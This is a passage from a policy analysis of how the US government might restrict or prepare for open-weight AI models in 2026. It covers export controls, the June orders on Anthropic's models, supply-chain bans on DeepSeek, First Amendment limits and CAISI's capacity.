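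Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, led the campaign. According to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, he said the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier, and that open models strengthen cybersecurity and let countries control their own AI. He also went to Washington to meet lawmakers, including Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who had just called for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models.

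Most of the letter's supporters had a commercial interest in open models. Microsoft sells access to them through its cloud service, and Meta and Nvidia publish their own. Nvidia also sells the chips that run them, so it gains when more companies host models themselves. According to The Decoder, many supporters wanted to weaken the market position of OpenAI and Anthropic. These interests don't make the arguments wrong. The signatories probably know a good deal about the benefits of open models, but they have less reason to look hard for the risks.

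OpenAI did not sign the letter at first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "glad to see this", and the company backed it by July 26, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026). Anthropic refused to sign.

#### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on July 27, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. He argued that this danger does not depend on whether the models' weights are open or whether American businesses use the models.

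Amodei thought that open weights increase the danger of cyber and biological attacks because developers cannot easily apply safeguards to open models or monitor their use. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that he disagreed with the letter's claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop.

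Anthropic had already proposed rules in June for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Under the proposal, the government could block models that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. These thresholds determine which developers would have to test their models, but not how much risk is acceptable, which is harder to judge. A developer below both financial thresholds would be exempt even if its model were as capable as Mythos Preview.

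Critics doubted that mandatory testing would differ from a ban. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of lobbying to hold back cheaper Chinese competitors, which Amodei denied. The blogger Xe Iaso argued in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026) that Anthropic's proposals would amount to a ban on open-weight models.

Iaso's objection has some force for the most capable models. A closed model might pass a test because of the filters on its developer's servers, while an equally capable open one fails because testers have removed its safeguards. The same rule could then permit every closed model and forbid the strongest open ones. But less capable open models would still pass, so the rule would not ban open models in general. And if an open model is more dangerous because nobody can supervise it, a fair test should produce different results.

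The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder. The report is plausible because both companies were losing business to cheaper competitors. Amodei denied seeking a ban but openly supported other measures against Chinese developers, so the report does not directly contradict him. It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's support for the letter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said he took no part in talks with the administration about banning Chinese models, but he spoke only for himself.

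#### Cairncross and the White House

At a briefing in July, Cairncross said the president's aims for AI required "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", while a senior official indicated the White House might take further action on Chinese open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models*. The two statements are compatible if the administration wants more American open models and fewer Chinese ones.

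By autumn, the administration's opposition to regulation was clearer. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Trump defended a hands-off approach by pointing to competition with China. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that on September 29 Cairncross rejected a "top-down regulatory regime" for the whole industry, and that two days later he again warned against overregulation and called for closer work with companies.

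Cairncross's view that AI mostly exposes old weaknesses in computer systems is in effect an argument from NTIA's third condition. If the underlying problem is equipment that its owners should have replaced years ago, replacing it protects them from more threats than restricting a model would. This argument is convincing for cyberattacks on neglected systems, but it does not apply to biological weapons, because people's vulnerability to them cannot be fixed with anything like a software update.

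### What the government decided

The dispute ended without a general ban. In August, the White House left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme. By mid-October, it had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

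The existing restrictions are limited and mainly based on where a model comes from. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian federal agencies to exclude DeepSeek's technology from their systems, according to Yeni Şafak. The order covers only DeepSeek, and other Chinese models have remained in government use. In September, Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

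Pressure for a tougher policy grew in November. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press. Huang was the most prominent opponent of restrictions. The following week, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips, but the rule does not restrict existing open models.

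The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed requiring American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Sources told Reuters that the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would help customers who care about a model's origin, and it would burden companies far less than a ban. It would not reduce misuse, because criminals would not comply.

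On November 20, the House committees recommended their bans on Chinese models in government work and sensitive infrastructure. On November 30, Amodei proposed a broader law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) ("Anthropic's chief proposes limits on model training") reports that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside testers, and wants the government to be able to block a model's training or use if its abilities pass certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

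The committees' bans would protect particular users from Chinese models, while Amodei's proposal would apply to dangerous models whoever made them. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and most American companies could still download and use Chinese open models.

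## Legal powers to restrict and how far they reach

No federal law deals specifically with publishing model weights. To restrict an open model, the government would have to ask Congress for a new law or use laws written for other purposes, such as controlling military technology or keeping risky suppliers out of federal systems. NTIA declined to examine these powers closely in 2024, but officials have since used two of them on AI models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two closed American models. In October, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order removing DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies.

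### Six restrictions, from mildest to strictest

The government has clear authority over its own computers and much less over what a private developer publishes.

| Restriction | Legal power | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in federal systems and contracts | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Agencies and their contractors |
| Duties on hosting platforms | Commerce's supply-chain power, for models from rival states; a new law for American models | Hosting sites and cloud companies in the US |
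| Staged release | Voluntary agreements; possibly an export-control letter | Developers who agree, or the one that receives the letter |
| Access for approved users only | Export licences, for foreign users; a new law for American users | The developer and the users it approves |
| Licensing before release | No general power; a new law or a much wider export rule | Developers in the US |
| Ban on publication | No general power; a new law or a much wider export rule | Anyone in the US who would publish the weights |

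A ban on using a model in federal systems is mild because everyone else can still use it. Duties on hosting platforms would affect ordinary users too. A rule could require a site such as Hugging Face to remove a named model, record who downloads it, or refuse to host versions with their safeguards removed.

In a staged release, a developer gives the model to a few partners or offers it as an online service, and publishes the weights later. Zhipu chose to do this with GLM-5.3, and OpenAI staggered the release of a closed model in June at the government's request.

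Limiting the weights to approved users works only while all of them keep the files secure. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, with 20 organisations, and about 87 per cent with 200. So a developer can share weights fairly safely with a few research laboratories, but not with a whole industry.

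Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before publishing a model, and could get it by passing tests. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argues that Congress has to set the standards and procedure if the federal government wants to switch leading models on and off. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment. Developers could publish safe models freely but would have to hold back dangerous ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects a ban but would require developers of open models to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

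### What counts as an export

Of the existing powers, export controls come closest to covering the release of weights. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control what leaves the country, and BIS does so through the Export Administration Regulations. A developer who wants to know whether it needs a licence has to answer four questions:

1. *Do the regulations cover the item?* They cover goods, software and "technology", which the Act defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use something.
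2. *Is anyone exporting it?* Sending or taking the item abroad is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States, unless that person is a permanent resident. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
3. *Does this export need a licence?* It does if BIS has listed the item for that destination, if a rule about dangerous users or uses applies, or if BIS has told the company so by letter.
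4. *Does an exception apply, or will BIS grant the licence?*

Rozenshtein thinks weights fit these rules best because weights are the technology itself. Copying a file of weights to a server in another country is much like sending blueprints there.

Using a hosted model is different because the weights stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and suggests that BIS does not clearly have that power already.

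Section 734.7 excludes from the regulations most published information and software, meaning material that anyone can obtain without restriction, including from a public website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exclusion with the First Amendment value of free access to information. The exclusion also has a practical basis, because an export licence specifies a recipient and a destination, and a public download has neither.

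The result is odd if officials are worried about China. If BIS put a model's weights on its control list, the developer would need a licence to send them to a company in Beijing but not to post them online, where any company there could download them.

BIS could change this by amending its own regulations. Those regulations still cover some published encryption software, and since 2020 they have covered certain files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Weights resemble the gun files because a computer can use them without anyone reading them. A similar clause for powerful models would turn export controls into a licensing system for publication, and someone would almost certainly challenge it in court.

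### What the AI Diffusion Rule left free

The Biden administration controlled some model weights but deliberately excluded those of open models. In January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added entry 4E091 to the control list for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. As Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains, companies could not export these weights to the third tier, which included China. Outside the first tier of close allies, only companies headquartered in a first-tier country could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

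Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* gives the practical reason: nobody can contain the worldwide distribution of weights after publication. The exemption made little difference at first, because Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold.

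BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open ones, even if training them took more than 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This applied the idea of marginal risk, because guarding a closed model's weights achieves little when anyone can download a better model. But the controls would therefore shrink as open models improved. If a developer published a model stronger than every closed one, the rule would no longer control any weights.

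BIS claimed control over weights that foreign companies trained on American-controlled hardware, but exempted weights that the companies published. This gave some countries a way around the rule, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that it encouraged countries in the middle tier to develop open models. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI in trusted hands, but it could have made more of it available to everyone.

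BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and did not enforce it before the formal removal in November 2026.

### The June 2026 order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

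BIS calls this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The two sides disagreed about whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

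On June 26, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the order on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 returned with more safeguards, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions in July, and the government never published any of this in the Federal Register, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

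The order's legal basis was weak for such a broad restriction. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technologies and a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

Lutnick also had to treat access to a hosted model as an export. Harvard Law Review noted that BIS had written in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But in the similar case of giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form, the regulations do not treat the transfer as a deemed export, even though an expert could laboriously work out the source code from the program. An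 Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

The order shows how fast the government can act on a closed model, but does little to show whether the government could stop an open one. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on that Tuesday, a letter on Friday would have come three days too late to stop their release. The law firm Paul, Weiss similarly warned that action after a release may fail when a model's weights are already known.

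Commerce would have had a stronger legal case against a developer that was about to publish weights, because handing over weights is much more clearly a release of technology than answering a question. Once the weights were public, the exclusion for published material would have made that case much weaker.

### Where export controls can still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. To be useful, a chokepoint has to be somewhere that developers or users depend on a company American law can reach. There are four plausible candidates:

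- *Computing power.* Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train a leading model, and many of those chips are American. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote computing applies here.
- *Closed models.* A developer that wants to distil an American model needs access to it. Controls on access would depend on the legal theory that Lutnick used in June, unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act.
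- *Unpublished weights.* Until an American developer publishes its weights, BIS can deal with a single company that has a known address.
- *Commercial hosting.* Even at half a byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most people who want to use the model have to rent servers or buy access from someone who has.

Controls on computing power and closed models can slow the development of future open models, but they don't affect models that are already public. Controls on hosting affect published models too, but users may be able to switch to foreign cloud companies or run smaller models on their own equipment.

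Just Security, a law and policy publication, warned that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the main advantage of openness while doing little about misuse inside the United States. This is a strong objection to controlling downloads, but a weaker one to controlling chips, because chip controls leave people free to use any model already published.

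### Powers over foreign technology

To keep a Chinese model out of American products, the government would need a power over what comes into the country. Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019, lets the Commerce Department prohibit a transaction in information technology from a foreign adversary if the transaction poses an unacceptable risk. In 2024, Commerce used this power to ban Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling its antivirus software in the United States.

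The order covers acquiring, importing, transferring, installing or using such technology, so it could apply both to a cloud company that sells access to Kimi K3 and to a student who downloads it. Commerce could enforce the order fairly easily against the cloud company, but it could hardly find every student.

The order also faces a legal obstacle because it relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president restrict "informational materials". In 2020, two federal courts blocked restrictions on the video service TikTok partly for this reason. A company defending its use of Kimi K3 could argue that the model's weights are informational materials, and no court appears to have settled this question. In July, the Treasury threatened Chinese developers with financial sanctions under the same Act, which would be subject to the same limit.

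Neither of these powers would help against an American developer. Executive Order 13873 concerns foreign adversaries, so it suits restrictions based on a model's origin. If officials feared what anyone could do with a model, they could use the order only if the model came from a foreign adversary.

### The order against DeepSeek

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gave the government a more secure legal power over its own systems. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* describes the procedure. A council of several agencies investigates a supplier and recommends action, and the supplier has 30 days to respond. The secretary of homeland security can then issue an exclusion or removal order for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for military systems, and the director of national intelligence for intelligence systems.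 The supplier can appeal to a federal court in Washington within 60 days.

This is much slower than an "is informed" letter, but the supplier gets a hearing and the order has a clear legal basis. The government had rarely used the law. It issued its first order, against the Swiss software company Acronis, in September 2025, almost seven years after the law passed.

The DHS order against DeepSeek bars civilian agencies from buying the company's products. Agencies must also remove any they already use, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order is dated July 24, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives the date as June 26. It appeared in the Federal Register on October 20.

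The order does not bind private businesses or individuals, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes, but it does affect companies that work for the government. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek in their government work, and must report any use they find within three business days.

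Agencies could request an exception within 60 days of the order, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). If the July date is right, that period ended on September 22, four weeks before the public learned of the order. DHS will review the order every year.

The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the director of national intelligence issued parallel orders covering a narrower range of products, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Neither gave reasons. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports that a Pentagon technology agency had already banned DeepSeek in January 2025 and that Congress had restricted it in intelligence systems late that year.

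DHS's reasons for its order mostly concern DeepSeek's app and online service. The company stores data on servers in China, where the government can demand it. It also collects personal information when people open accounts, and federal employees might type sensitive information into the chatbot. These concerns don't apply to an agency that downloads the weights and runs them on a computer with no connection to DeepSeek.

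DHS also wrote that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate from the weights. DHS may have better evidence that it did not publish. The published evidence makes a good case for banning the app but a weak one for removing every product built on the weights. A cautious buyer may still reasonably avoid a model that it cannot fully check, especially when there are alternatives.

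The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could also be read too broadly. It clearly covers a chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights, but it might also cover a model trained on DeepSeek's answers, or an accounting program with some code written by DeepSeek. A contractor could spend a lot of money looking for traces of DeepSeek that pose no risk.

Because the order covers only DeepSeek, a contractor could switch to a model from Moonshot or Alibaba and still comply. The House committees' proposed bans would close that gap in federal work.

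### Whether publishing weights is speech

Any restriction on publication in the United States would face a challenge under the First Amendment. The argument began with an encryption program called Snuffle, which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote in the 1990s as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Export rules required him to get permission to share the source code or a paper about it, and the State Department refused. As a Lawfare essay recounts, Bernstein sued, and a district court held that the source code was speech, just like the paper. The export rule was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that it stopped people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. Courts very rarely allow prior restraints.

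An appeals court upheld the ruling two to one in 1999, but it withdrew its decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein's victory is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider what the code does when it runs. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the government needs an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which applies to most rules aimed at the content of speech, requires a compelling reason and the narrowest workable rule.

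A programmer could learn Bernstein's method by reading Snuffle's code, but someone who opens a file of weights sees only billions of numbers. The Lawfare essay on Bernstein argues that people have no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

However, readability cannot be the whole test, because the First Amendment protects recorded music even though nobody can read the grooves of a vinyl record. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models deserve the strongest protection because they model expressive activity, or "pure speech", though it accepts that lawmakers can regulate AI systems. This reasoning would not extend easily to a biological design tool, which models proteins or DNA. The government might therefore have more freedom to restrict some of the models that worry it most.

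The comparison with a record also has a weak point, because a record carries what a musician chose to express. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle. Everyone at OpenAI might reject that opinion, so it is hard to say whose speech it is. The essay still accepts that some laws on weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

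Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but concludes that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible because the protections would add little burden if courts later decide that weights are not speech, and may keep the system from being struck down if courts decide that they are.

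The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. It required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the law did not protect the film. A similar system for weights might give officials 30 days to approve a release or ask a judge to block it, and allow publication if they did neither. The June letter had none of these features.

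Evidence of marginal risk would also matter in court. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government has to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it. This would be difficult if anyone could already download an equally dangerous model from a Chinese developer. Thresholds and test results would help the government's case if they compared the model with existing alternatives.

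The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot probably could not use the amendment to defend releasing a model from Beijing. But the court recognised in a 1965 case about foreign political mail that Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. American users and hosting sites could therefore challenge a ban on Kimi K3 themselves.

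The government's best recent precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. The court based its decision on TikTok's collection of Americans' data. That reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's app much better than a ban on its weights, which people can run without sending data anywhere.

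Judges usually defer to the government on national security, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency. Those decisions can still be challenged as unconstitutional. A narrow rule with a fast appeal would have a fair chance of surviving such a challenge, but an open-ended ban on publishing weights probably would not.

### What each restriction would reach

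A restriction can be perfectly legal and still miss the people it is meant to stop.

| Restriction | A foreign developer | Copies already downloaded | A determined attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in federal systems | Loses government customers | Agencies and contractors remove theirs | No effect |
| Duties on American hosts | Has to find hosts elsewhere | Stay in use | A minor inconvenience |
| Staged release or approved users | No effect unless it agrees | No effect | A delay, until publication or a leak |
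| Licensing or a ban on publication | No effect outside the US | No effect | Has to use a foreign or older model |

The government has some influence over foreign developers even without legal authority. Z.AI offers its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). To keep that business, it might agree to give defenders early access. If it refused, the government could punish the company but could not prevent the release. The Entity List did not stop the release of GLM-5.3.

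The supply-chain powers can remove a published model from agencies, contractors and perhaps other American companies. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) therefore goes too far in stating that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, though the claim is largely true if the aim is to stop misuse.

Suppose 10,000 American companies and 50 criminal groups use an open model, and the government bans it. If 95 per cent of the companies comply and none of the criminals do, 9,500 companies stop using the model and all 50 criminal groups keep it. The ban has mostly worked if officials were worried about a backdoor or dependence on China, but it has failed if they were worried about cyberattacks. It may also have taken away a tool that some of the companies used for defence.

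The June order had a similar problem even though it concerned closed models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. Moonshot published Kimi K2.7-Code in the week of the order, and GLM-5.2 followed a few days later. Neither was necessarily as capable as Mythos 5, but foreign users could download both without permission.

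In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented. The United States could enforce one against its own developers and large companies. Only Beijing could effectively ban the publication of Chinese models, since it has authority over Moonshot and Zhipu that Washington lacks.

Beijing may be moving in that direction for its own reasons. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington research centre, Reuters reported in July that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as strict as barring public release. Cheung and Wang describe an emerging Chinese policy under which developers would publish basic models freely, submit more advanced ones to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country.

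China released its draft export catalogue in October. CNAS wrote in introducing its analysis, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, that the draft signalled a possible shift in China's long support for open models. If China held back its strongest future models, an American restriction would become more effective because attackers would have fewer alternatives. But China could relax its rules whenever that suited its companies, and an American policy that depended on those rules would then stop working.

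## What being ready to act requires

A legal power to restrict an open model is of little use if officials cannot decide when to use it, or if deciding takes longer than the warning time they get. Readiness is the ability to choose a response to a dangerous model and carry it out before people do serious harm with it. Officials learn from monitoring only what a model can do, and restricting its weights is only one possible response. Through monitoring, CAISI found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open model to date. To be ready, officials would also have needed to know which hospitals and power companies to warn that day, what to tell them to fix, and who would contact them.

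NTIA admitted in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks from these models and respond to them effectively. It asked for four things:

- staff from several fields, including technical specialists, social scientists, policy analysts, and lawyers who know subjects such as privacy, free speech and foreign policy
- access to AI models, including closed ones
- close cooperation between agencies, because the effects of these models do not fit within one department
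- a set of possible responses for each risk, based on what the law allows each agency to do

By the end of 2026, the government had made most progress on access, through its testing agreements with American developers.

### CAISI's staff and budget

CAISI does much of the work NTIA described, but it is small and has no permanent head. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. In April, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

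The same story reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. CAISI released its findings on GLM-5.3 in September, so the halt cannot have been complete. But even a partial halt weakens preparation, because companies and local governments cannot act on results they haven't seen.

Worst-case studies of open models cost more than standard tests, so a small budget makes them especially hard to fund. CAISI has yet to publish one. CAISI's evaluations also have not weighed the benefits of open models against their harms, a task that partly calls for the social scientists NTIA wanted.

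Congress may give CAISI more money. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) ("Republicans in the US are trying to lock in weak AI regulation") reports that a bill Obernolte co-wrote would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the current budget. Its supporters want to pass it before January 3, 2027, when a new Congress with a Democratic majority begins and the bill would have to be reintroduced.

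Even if the bill passes, Congress still has to appropriate the money, and CAISI then has to hire people and get them security clearances. The extra funding would do little to help with a dangerous model that appears in the spring.

### What secret testing can contribute

The security agencies may be better prepared than public documents suggest. Specialists from the NSA and the Energy Department already take part in the testing group that CAISI oversees. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee also attached a classified annex to their November report.

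But most of the people who would have to respond work outside the government. A hospital's security team cannot prevent an attack if it learns about the weakness only afterward, so someone has to turn secret findings into public warnings. The NSA, CISA and the FBI have already published a joint warning, their September advisory on distillation. In a similar advisory about a dangerous capability, they could tell companies which equipment to fix first without explaining how to attack it.

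### Who would choose a response

The commerce secretary can send an export-control letter, and the secretary of homeland security can remove a product from civilian agencies. Nobody has clear public responsibility for choosing between these measures, or for deciding that neither is necessary because better defences would work.

Control of CAISI is also moving. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that, about six months before October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

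This could speed up decisions, since the testers would work for people who advise the president. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. An administration that wants American open models to succeed also has a reason to play down a danger in one of them and to exaggerate the same danger in a Chinese model. Publishing the threshold before the test would make either much harder to hide.

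#### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI. Four officials lead it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to The Tribune's *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI*.

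The group has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI, review existing laws and recommend responses to threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. If the 120 days began with the announcement, they end on February 1, 2027. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump also assigned the group to deal with operators of critical infrastructure. That could be useful for open models, because these operators need early warning of which attacks to expect.

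The Force may recommend a good plan, but it is unclear whether it could carry one out. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that Trump did not specify the Force's authority or oversight duties. The secretaries of commerce and homeland security, who hold the powers most relevant to open models, are not among its leaders.

Clayton has said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. This is more convincing when a company sells access to a closed model than when a foreign developer offers a model as a free download. A victim might not know which model the attacker used, and might have no American company to sue.

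No agency appears to have published a plan for responding to a dangerous open model, and no public account of the Force's work includes one. NTIA's grid of responses to a weapons risk was only an illustration. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members formed a caucus in November that will also act as a rapid-response group after AI incidents. Its members will use their contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what went wrong and advise Congress. That could improve later laws, but the caucus has no authority to order companies or agencies to act.

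#### The channel with China

The US government would need China's help to delay a Chinese release. On September 25, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue between the two governments, with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither government appears to have published a procedure for open models.

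Such a procedure could be useful because Moonshot and Zhipu both waited a week or two after announcing their latest models to publish the weights. If American testers found a serious danger during that time, officials could ask Beijing to have the developer delay publication. Beijing might have its own reasons to agree, since Chinese hospitals and power companies use much of the same software as American ones.

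But the request would be hard to make convincingly. Chinese officials could easily suspect Washington of trying to hold back a competitor, especially while the US government promotes American models. To persuade them, American officials might have to share test results they would rather keep secret. A channel for incidents may also be used only after something has gone wrong, when the weights are already public.

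### Defences that work against any model

NTIA wrote that in many cases the most effective way to reduce a risk is to intervene at a later point on the way to harm, rather than restricting the model weights. Its examples included controls on dangerous materials, limits on access to weapons data, more secure computer systems and support for victims. These measures help whether an attacker uses an open model, a closed one or none, and they still help after a model is released. They also avoid most of the legal problems of stopping someone from publishing.

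#### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually need to buy pieces of DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. The federal government has encouraged this screening mainly by telling scientists with federal grants to buy from suppliers that do it, which does not cover buyers without federal funding. In May 2025, Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline.

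Screening works well only if nearly every supplier does it. If 19 out of 20 suppliers screen their orders, an attacker who tries all 20 can still get the DNA from the one that doesn't. Attackers might also split an order between suppliers, or alter a sequence so that screening software does not recognise it.

#### Repairing software faster

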